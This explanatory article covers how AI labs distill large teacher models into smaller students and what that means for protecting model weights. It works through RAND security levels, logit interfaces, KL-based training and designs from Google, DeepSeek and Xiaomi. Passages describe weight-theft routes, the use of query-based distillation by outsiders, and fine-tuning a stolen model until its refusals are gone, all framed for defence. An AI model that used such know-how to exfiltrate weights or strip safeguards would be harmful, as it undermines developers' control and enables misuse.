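# Distilling Frontier AI Models into Smaller Ones Inside the Lab: Security of the Teacher and the Student

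## What is distillation, and why does it matter for the security of model weights?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, capable and expensive to run, while the student is smaller and cheaper. AI companies distill their own largest models to make the small ones they sell. The process uses the teacher heavily and produces a student that the company then copies onto many machines. Both matter for security, because a company's most valuable model is stored as a file of numbers that someone could steal.

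Those numbers are the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, puts the ratio at about four tokens for every three words.

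Small models are commercially attractive mainly because they need less memory and arithmetic. To produce one token, a computer has to read the weights from memory and perform roughly two operations with each. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher has one trillion weights and a student has twenty billion. At four bits per weight, the teacher fills 500 gigabytes and needs several AI chips working together, while the student fills 10 gigabytes and fits on one. The student also needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic, so its answers cost less and arrive sooner. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, which narrows the gap in arithmetic but not the gap in memory. Companies distill small models instead of training them on ordinary text alone because a student that learns from a good teacher usually ends up more capable than a model of the same size trained without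 one.

### One request, three kinds of access

Suppose someone sends the teacher the words "The capital of Australia is". Software splits the phrase into tokens and runs them through the weights. The result is a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary, which might have 100,000 entries. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

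pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say that "Canberra" has a logit of 5, "Sydney" 3 and "Melbourne" 1, and that everything else scores too low to matter. The probabilities are then about 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The software picks one token, typically by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

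The interface determines how much of this the requester receives. A sampling interface returns only the text, here "Canberra". A logit interface returns some or all of the logits or probabilities, so the requester also learns that "Sydney" was the runner-up and how far behind it was. That extra detail is useful for training a student. Raw weight access is the ability to read or copy the weight file, or the memory that holds it. Whoever has it can compute the text, the probabilities and every intermediate result for any prompt, without sending the company another request. The chosen token takes a few bytes, the full list of logits about 200 kilobytes at two bytes each, and the weights of the assumed teacher 500 gigabytes.

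### Why a stolen copy is a lasting loss

Many of a developer's safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as filtering prompts, watching for suspicious accounts and cutting off customers. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines avoids all of these and leaves no log with the developer. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can continue training the model until it no longer refuses.

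Stealing the weights also avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are from 2024 and both costs have changed since, but training is still the larger expense. Besides the weights, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

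A developer also can't revoke leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password; at best, it can find out who has them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Developers likewise lose control of weights they release on purpose (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

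An incident from April 2026 shows the difference between using a model and having its weights. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. This was a serious lapse, but a company can end such a lapse by closing the access, which would not have worked if the group had copied the weights. The lapse was more serious because of Mythos's cyber capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes it as the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help.

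### Five levels of security

How well a company should protect its model weights depends on which attackers it expects. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report lists 38 ways to gain access to weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of what the level asks for the weights |
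|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Internal storage, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Storage on servers only, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | A few central storage sites, access only through interfaces that resist copying |
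| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Separate machines, with limits on output built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the scale as a way to calibrate defences, not as a compliance standard. It does not specify which level a model needs, since that depends on what the model can do. The experts agreed much less about the top of the scale, SL4 and SL5, than about the bottom. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

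The five levels are still the common reference. RAND's June 2024 revision of the report only added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended an appendix. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a separate five-level scale for research know-how, which needs different handling from a file because it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Most recent work concerns SL5, which RAND judged to be out of reach in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that companies can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology, provided they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. These conditions are demanding, and the design is meant for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit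 group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies, has drafted a broader standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the original RAND report, goes further and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

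The companies appear to be well below that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading developers at about SL3. If this is right, they can expect to stop criminals but not a determined government.

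### Narrow interfaces, and why distillation tests them

Starting at SL3, RAND also recommends that even authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, because an insider, or an intruder with an insider's credentials, can copy whatever the insider can read. Most work with a model requires running the weights but not reading them directly. A company that confines its staff to a few simple operations has fewer people to watch and less code to defend, and it can examine that code closely.

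The report describes three acceptable arrangements. In one, the security team certifies specific interfaces as hard to abuse. Ordinary users send text in and get only tokens or logits back. Trusted researchers who fine-tune the model can also run data forward through the network and pass training corrections back. The team has to check for indirect copying as well as code that openly copies the file. For example, a function that returns a single weight on request may look harmless, but an engineer could call it repeatedly to get them all. Another arrangement lets researchers run any code they like on a server whose total output stays very small, for instance under 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. The third gives researchers unrestricted access inside a sealed room, with no outside network connection and no way to take storage devices out.

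At higher security levels, hardware enforces these restrictions. At SL4, RAND wants confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs only approved code and releases only the model's response. Anthropic has published design principles for an inference service of this kind, meant to keep both users' data and the model secret.

These measures make work less convenient, and not everyone RAND consulted thought they were worth it. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights and fit none of the three arrangements. Experts had a heated dispute over output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

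A student learns from the teacher's text or probabilities, which a narrow interface can supply. But the teacher has to process very large datasets, often for a team that had no part in training it and will want the work done quickly. The simplest engineering solution may be to load the teacher's weights on the same machines that train the student. This creates another copy of the weights and gives another group of people a way to reach it. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that attackers get past a company's main defences.

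If the team goes through the interface instead, its traffic will look a lot like an attack, because outsiders can also distill a model by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. RAND therefore recommends blocking suspicious volumes of queries and limiting how many each set of credentials can make. An in-house distillation job would break both rules, so the company has to exempt it, and an intruder could exploit that exemption. The saved answers need guarding too. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a thief could use them for distillation. Their main defence against theft of the weights is a physical cap on the data leaving the machines that hold them. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, which may not be the case during distillation.

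The draft standard allows lower-risk models to run outside the most protected machines, and a company will naturally want to put its students in that category. A student is also much easier to steal because its file is smaller. At 400 kilobytes per hour, an output limit that RAND gives as an example, copying out the 500-gigabyte teacher assumed earlier would take about 143 years, and copying out the 10-gigabyte student would take less than three. RAND warns that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

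Distillation raises two security questions. Can a company distill from the teacher at commercial scale while keeping the teacher's weights behind an interface that returns only text or probabilities? And does the student inherit enough of the teacher's capability to need the same level of protection? A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to the other, because a thief who cannot reach a well-guarded teacher may settle for a student that can do most of the same things.

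## What does a student model learn from its teacher's outputs?

Like any language model, a student learns by predicting the next token in a text, and training software adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to a target. In distillation, the teacher supplies the target, which it can do in three ways. It can write answers for the student to copy. It can return its probabilities for each next token in a fixed collection of text, such as books or web pages. Or it can score every token the student has written. Collecting answers requires only a sampling interface, while probabilities and scores require a logit interface.

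The signals differ in how much the student learns from each token and in whether it trains on text like what it generates itself. Recent research is mostly about which text to train on.

### Copying the teacher's answers

To train on the teacher's text, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. Write x for the prompt, yₜ for the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and q for the student's probability. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is the cross-entropy:

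L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is small if the student already gave the teacher's token a high probability, and large if it did not. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples uses the same calculation, so developers can use their existing software unchanged.

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this approach for machine translation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities for every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many. Kim and Rush kept only the best one that the teacher found with beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once. For German to English, that translation carried on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability. Even so, a student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, and ran ten times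 faster. On English to German, a student trained this way also did better than one that learned the teacher's word-by-word probabilities for human translations.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A saved answer records which tokens the teacher chose, but not the probabilities it gave the alternatives. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that these probabilities hold much of what a model has learned. In their example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the gap reflects what the model has learned about which things look alike.

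Tiny probabilities have little effect on training, however. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one evens them out. At T = 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The developer applies the same temperature to the student and trains it to close the gap between the two sets of numbers. The usual measure of that gap is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. With pᵢ(T) for the teacher's probability of token i at that temperature and qᵢ(T) for the student's, the loss is

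L = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log [pᵢ(T) / qᵢ(T)]

The factor T² compensates for the weaker corrections at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. This differs from forward KL only by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which the student cannot change, so both losses train the student identically.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the images used for distillation included no 3s, but the student still recognised about 87 per cent of the 3s in the test. Adjusting a single number, the student's overall bias against answering "3", raised this to 98.6 per cent. The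 student's only information about 3s came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had given to images of other digits.

### What a single token teaches

A small example shows how the two signals are related. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and only three tokens matter. The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "cold" 0.2 and "ready" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the forward KL is

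0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The correction to each of the student's logits is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. It raises "hot" by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each, before scaling by the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step.

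Now suppose the student sees only one token that the teacher has drawn at random. The calculation treats that token as having probability 1 and the others as having 0, so the correction depends on the draw:

| What the student trains on | How often | Change to "hot" | Change to "cold" | Change to "ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | Always | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The sampled token "hot" | 70% | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
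| The sampled token "cold" | 20% | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| The sampled token "ready" | 10% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

In three draws out of ten, the correction moves "hot" in the wrong direction. Over many draws the errors cancel, and the average correction for "hot" is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same correction that the full probabilities give at once. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning on teacher text as a one-sample estimate of forward KL. So the student learns the same thing on average from text alone as from the probabilities, but it needs much more text to do so.

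### Why students get lost in their own text

Both methods so far are off-policy, meaning that the student trains on text it did not write. When people use the student, though, it has to continue its own text. Suppose it drops a minus sign while solving an algebra problem. The teacher's saved solutions contain few such slips, so the student has had little training in continuing after one, let alone noticing it. This makes another mistake more likely, which would take the student even further from anything in its training. Researchers call this exposure bias.

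*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the concern to older work on machines that learn by imitating an expert. In the worst case, the total loss from small imitation errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a student has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each token, and everything from its first mistake onward is wasted. An answer of 100 tokens then loses about 5 tokens on average, and an answer of 200 loses about 19. Real models often recover from mistakes, so these figures are a worst case, but they show why the problem matters most for long answers.

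On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at each position in those answers. The training software moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and then the updated student writes a new batch. If the student drops a minus sign in an answer, it learns what the teacher would probably write from that point.

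*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested a general version of this method, which can mix the student's text with text from a fixed collection. The teacher had about 3 billion weights and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Compared with students trained by older distillation methods, on-policy students improved on their starting point 2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. For two of these three tasks, the on-policy students were still trained with forward KL, so their training differed from the older methods mainly in who wrote the text.

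Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, also had the student write, but they changed the measure to reverse KL, which swaps the two models:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log (qᵢ / pᵢ)

Training averages the reverse KL over the text that the student writes. For the soup example, the reverse KL is −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats, close to the forward value because the two models nearly agree. The measures diverge when the models disagree. If the teacher gives some token a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001, that token adds 0.46 to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse. If the probabilities are swapped, the token adds 0.46 to the reverse KL instead. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL pushes it to avoid what the teacher would rarely write. Gu and colleagues argued that a small student cannot cover everything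 and does better by getting fewer kinds of answer right.

Their method also caused new problems. Small students sometimes began repeating phrases, which the teacher scored highly, or giving very short answers. They addressed this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's choice of tokens, with a weight of 20 per cent, and by adjusting the scores for length.

Reverse KL has a practical attraction too. A developer can estimate it from a single number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token that the student actually wrote:

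log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)

This takes little compute but is less informative. Suppose the student writes "The soup is ready". The teacher gives "ready" half the probability that the student does, so the correction lowers its logit by 0.55. It also raises "hot" by 0.35 and "cold" by 0.21, although the student already rates "cold" too highly. As Song and Zheng explain, a penalty on one token does not show which token would be better. The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to the probabilities that the student already gave them, so the logit of a good token barely rises if the student gave it almost no probability. Here, too, the errors cancel over many samples.

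### The Thinking Machines experiments

The AI company Thinking Machines used this one-number estimate in experiments it published in October 2025. Its *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method with reinforcement learning, in which the student also writes its own attempts but typically learns only whether the final answer was right. In distillation, the teacher scores every token, so the scores also show where an attempt went wrong.

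One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading steps. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. The scores measure how far the student's text departs from what the teacher would write at each point, which is not quite the same as whether the text is correct.

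The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, the student solved 60 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70 per cent. Thinking Machines estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. The on-policy stage took roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for teacher and student together, about a ninth of the computation needed to fine-tune on 2 million existing answers. If the teacher has to write those answers first, the fraction falls to about a thirtieth.

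These savings are extrapolated, since the company did not run the larger fine-tuning job. The cost figures are also based on a teacher with 32 billion weights, but the run used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better. The headline result is therefore about a student catching up with a better-trained model of its own size, not with a much larger one.

In one of two smaller experiments, the company improved a model through reinforcement learning on mathematics, then distilled the result back into the original. After 5,120 attempts at a single prompt, the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. It must have learned a general way of working through problems, since the answer to one would not have helped it with the others. In the other experiment, training on internal company documents had lowered a model's score for following instructions from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation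 from the version from before that training raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. In both experiments, teacher and student began as the same model, which probably made the transfer easier.

### Comparing the signals under equal conditions

In older comparisons, on-policy methods tended to use reverse KL and off-policy methods forward KL, so it was hard to tell which choice produced the gain. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) separated the two choices in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. They distilled Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion weights into a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion, using one set of mathematics problems. Either the teacher or the student wrote the training text, and the loss was either forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary. Every run lasted 1,000 steps with the same settings, and answers were limited to either 128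 or 4,096 tokens.

The table gives results for the smaller teacher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the average length of the student's answers after the longer training, where the limit was 8,192 tokens.

| Who wrote the text | Loss | Accuracy after 128-token training | Accuracy after 4,096-token training | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL | 37.7% | 42.1% | 6,257 |
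| Teacher | Reverse KL | 41.3% | 43.5% | 7,951 |
| Student | Forward KL | 34.3% | 46.4% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 47.4% | 8,189 |

When training texts were short, who wrote them made little difference on average. When they were long, the student's own text gave a 3.55-point advantage in accuracy across both teachers and four sets of problems, which fits the idea that mistakes accumulate with length. Reverse KL also raised accuracy, by 2.45 points on average, but in long training it made the student's predictions nearly deterministic and its answers run on towards the length limit. It also tended to leave a worse starting point for later reinforcement learning. One reverse-KL student fell from about 45 per cent to 36 during that stage, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from 40 to 45.

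The on-policy runs took about 16 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In the 128-token setting, each on-policy step required about 84 trillion operations, against 23 trillion for a step that reused the teacher's saved text and probabilities. The smaller figure excludes the computation needed to produce the saved data, but a developer who can reuse that data across many runs may still get more accuracy for the same money by training off-policy.

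The schedule of text lengths affected the result more than the choice of signal did. When the same researchers began with short texts and lengthened them only while the student's predictions stayed varied, on-policy reverse KL reached 61.4 per cent on MATH500 instead of 47.4, with answers of about 1,000 tokens. The student was also very weak by current standards, and it solved less than 3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems in every run in the table.

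A later study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), found less benefit from on-policy text. The researchers distilled a Llama model with 8 billion weights into one with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent on-policy and 73 per cent off-policy. Forward KL scored between 71 and 73 per cent whoever wrote the text, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent depending on the settings. These results may conflict less with the mathematics study than they appear to, because the answers were short, about 100 tokens on average, and the learning rates were at least 20 times higher than in that study. High learning rates seem to hurt reverse KL in particular. On-policy text did raise accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent when the researchers moved the students to a harder version of the arithmetic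 task.

Piskorz and colleagues also tested whether students copy habits unrelated to the task by telling the teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL, which mostly kept to English. This is likely because once a student has begun a sentence in English, even a teacher told to reason in Spanish gives English continuations a fair probability.

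On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to be available throughout training, because the student keeps writing new text. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They had the student write all its answers before training, had the teacher score them once, and reused the saved scores throughout. They tested this shortcut on 17 pairs of models with up to 235 billion weights, all trained on mathematics. It did better than full on-policy distillation in 14 pairs, came within 2.6 points in the other three, and ran up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair, the student's average score on competition problems rose from 9.0 per cent to 26.2 per cent with the full method and to 39.8 per cent with the shortcut.

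The gain was largest where teacher and student disagreed most about which tokens were plausible. As training continues, a badly matched student's answers get longer and wander into text that the teacher would rarely write, where the teacher's scores are a poor guide. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion that reverse KL can favour incorrect openings when answers are long. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student has not already met in training. For a well-matched pair, fresh student text can still be slightly better. Otherwise, a company can run the teacher as a single batch job over saved drafts, with no live connection between the two models while the student trains.

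## How do AI companies distill their own models, and who gets access to the teacher?

Google runs the teacher in advance and saves its probabilities to train Gemini Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini Pro, and all Gemini models smaller than Flash. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report by Google's Gemini team, covers the method in one paragraph. Saving a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the training text would take too much storage, so Google keeps only k of them per position. This still multiplies the storage by k, but Google judged the extra storage worthwhile because distillation improved the small models so much.

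As an illustration with assumed numbers, a trillion tokens of text take about 4 terabytes at four bytes per token. Storing 64 probabilities per position, at six bytes each for the token's number and its probability, would take 384 terabytes. Storing all 100,000 at two bytes each would take 200,000 terabytes. The one-trillion-weight teacher assumed earlier takes half a terabyte, so even the 64-probability version is hundreds of times larger than the teacher. Google's description omits the real value of k, the number of tokens and the name of the teacher. Google has since released newer Gemini models, so its method may have changed.

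Google also distills its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the smaller Gemma 2 models on the teacher's probabilities for each token, with the same cross-entropy loss that Hinton and colleagues used. According to *Model Maps* (2026), which reviews developers' technical reports, Google distilled the versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights.

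Even small students train on a lot of hardware. Google used 512 of its AI chips to train the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and 4,096 for the one with 9 billion. It trained the Gemini 2.5 family on several groups of 8,960 chips, spread over more than one data centre. If the teacher had to respond during training, Google might want a copy of it near each group. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that training on saved probabilities doesn't require running the teacher, so none of these machines has to hold the teacher's weights.

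Public accounts of distillation are incomplete. *Model Maps* finds that the teacher often comes from the same organisation as the student, but that some developers do not name it. Apple, for instance, trained an on-device model with an unnamed teacher. Developers also often train one model on text generated by another without calling this distillation, so the practice is more common than reported. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published little about how they make their smaller models, and most of the technical detail comes from Google and Chinese companies.

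### Combining several teachers

DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two Chinese developers, use distillation to combine several specialist models into one. Training a single model in many fields at once can improve it in one field but make it worse in another, so they train the specialists separately and use them all to teach one student. The student is the company's main model rather than a cheaper version of it, so the purpose is different from Google's. The engineering problem is similar, though, and these companies describe their solutions in much more detail than Google does.

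*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics and coding, into one student. The method is on-policy, and training minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(q‖pᵢ)

Here q is the student's probabilities, pᵢ is teacher i's probabilities, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because the one-number estimate that Thinking Machines used often makes training unstable. Its account of this stage doesn't list the teachers or give the number of tokens.

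The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and DeepSeek found it impractical to save full logits from so many teachers, even on disk. It saves an earlier result instead. A language model computes its logits in a final step,

z = Wh

where h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the rest of the model has produced for that position, and W is a table of weights called the prediction head. DeepSeek saves h and multiplies it by W while the student trains. If h contains 7,000 numbers (an assumption), it takes 14 kilobytes per token instead of 200. But W is part of the teacher. With 100,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it holds 700 million weights, or 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and DeepSeek has to load it onto the chips that train the student.

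DeepSeek keeps the full teachers in central storage. To use one, the training system loads its weights, splits them across machines and runs the student's text through them. DeepSeek built this for a practically unlimited number of teachers, each with up to trillions of weights. The training system therefore has access to every teacher's raw weights, not just an interface that returns logits. DeepSeek does not specify who controls that storage or whether it is separate from the file system behind its sandboxes, the hundreds of thousands of isolated environments in which its models run code.

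Xiaomi runs its teachers as services separate from the training system. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. Xiaomi starts with one fine-tuned model and uses reinforcement learning to train copies of it as separate teachers for mathematics, coding, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. Another copy becomes the student. When the student finishes an answer, the training software sends it to the teacher for that field. The teacher returns the probability it assigns to each token in the answer, or the probabilities of its few most likely tokens at each position. Returning only the most likely tokens keeps the messages short but requires a small correction to the loss because the others are missing.

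Ma and colleagues chose this design because it was simpler and faster than running the teachers inside the training loop, not for security. A model can read a finished answer all at once, which is much faster than writing it. The teachers read each answer while the student was writing others, so they added almost no time to training. The method also needed little data. In a smaller experiment with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the student reached its teachers' level after about 25,000 samples for instruction following and 30,000 for software engineering. Reinforcement learning on all fields together needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each field to come close.

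Xiaomi's service is in effect a logit interface, and it worked for a model with 309 billion weights. But it would protect less here than in ordinary distillation, because the student and its teachers start from the same weights. Anyone who can read the student's weights already has a model close to the teachers, so hiding the teachers protects only what the specialist training added. A team training a much smaller student may have nothing like the teacher on its machines, in which case hiding the teacher would protect far more.

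Other software mixes the two designs. *LoongSage* (2026), a framework for training large models, keeps idle teachers in the machines' ordinary memory and moves them onto the AI chips when needed. Like DeepSeek's system, it sends hidden states between machines, and it divides the teacher's prediction head among the chips the same way it divides the student. Companies that prefer a separate service can use open-source training tools from Hugging Face, which already support a separate teacher server, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

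### From the teacher's checkpoint to the released student

No developer appears to have published a full account of which staff and systems can access the teacher at each step of distillation. The table below follows a typical process from the finished teacher to the released student. The technical reports document some of it, and the rest is inference from how companies normally train and run large models.

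| Step | Where the teacher's weights are | Who is likely to need access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the finished teacher | Training storage, with backups and earlier versions | The team that trained it, storage administrators | Inference |
| Convert it for efficient use | A new file, at lower precision | Engineers who prepare models for use | *DeepSeek-V4* documents the lower precision; the separate file is inference |
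| Run it on the training text | Memory of every group of machines that runs it | Operators of those machines | Ma and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V4* and *LoongSage* |
| Save its outputs | Not in the output store, which holds text, probabilities or hidden states | The team that prepares training data | *Gemini 2.5* and *DeepSeek-V4* document the stores; the team is inference |
| Train the student | Nowhere new, or the prediction head, or the whole teacher, depending on the design | The student's team, cluster administrators | The same reports document the designs; the people are inference |
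| Test the student against the teacher | Possibly another running copy | Evaluation staff | Inference |
| Release the student | Nowhere new | Staff who run the student, sometimes customers | Inference |

Conversion makes the teacher easier to steal. During training, DeepSeek keeps a version of the model's weights at 32 bits each. To run the model, it reduces most of them to 4 bits, and it trains its models, including teachers, to cope with the lost precision. Going from 32 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the trillion-weight teacher assumed earlier from a 4-terabyte file to the 500-gigabyte one. The smaller file should work nearly as well, and a thief could copy it out in an eighth of the time.

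Running the teacher on a large dataset then requires many copies at once. If the company wants probabilities for a trillion tokens within 30 days, it must process about 386,000 tokens per second. If one group of machines can process 20,000 per second, the company needs about 20 groups, each with the whole teacher in memory. The company may already be running other copies for customers, but it will probably not want to slow those down for a training job. If it uses ten specialist teachers, it must also convert, store and load ten sets of weights, and each teacher may be better in its own field than the model the company finally releases.

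Technical reports do not cover what happens when one team hands the teacher to another, but the way computing clusters usually work suggests that the main risk is giving more people access to the raw weights than intended. If the team that trained the teacher lets the student team's software read the weight file, anyone who can change that software's code can make it copy the weights somewhere else. If 30 engineers can change it, 30 more people have raw weight access in practice. The administrators of the student team's machines may gain it as well. The software may also leave copies on local disks so that the next run starts faster, and these can easily outlast the project.

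If the first team instead runs the teacher as a service, the student team needs only a network address and a credential to use it. The weights can then be read only by the people who could already read them and whoever operates the service.

Job scheduling can also increase the number of machines that hold the teacher's weights. On DeepSeek's cluster, a scheduler can interrupt any job at any time to make room for more urgent work, and the interrupted job may restart on different machines. Over several weeks, a teacher's weights could therefore pass through much more hardware than they occupy at any one moment, and the company would have to secure all of it.

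*MOPD*'s first author did the work as an intern at Xiaomi, and several co-authors also have university affiliations. The author list does not show who could read the weights, and an intern could do much of this research through the teacher service alone. Still, a company should not assume that the people who work on distillation are the same few long-serving employees it trusts with its most valuable model.

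### When a partner distills the model: Apple and Gemini

People outside the company that made the teacher can also get access to it. The best-known case is Google's agreement to let Apple build on Gemini. In a joint statement published on 12 January, Apple and Google announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). These models power Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that includes Siri.

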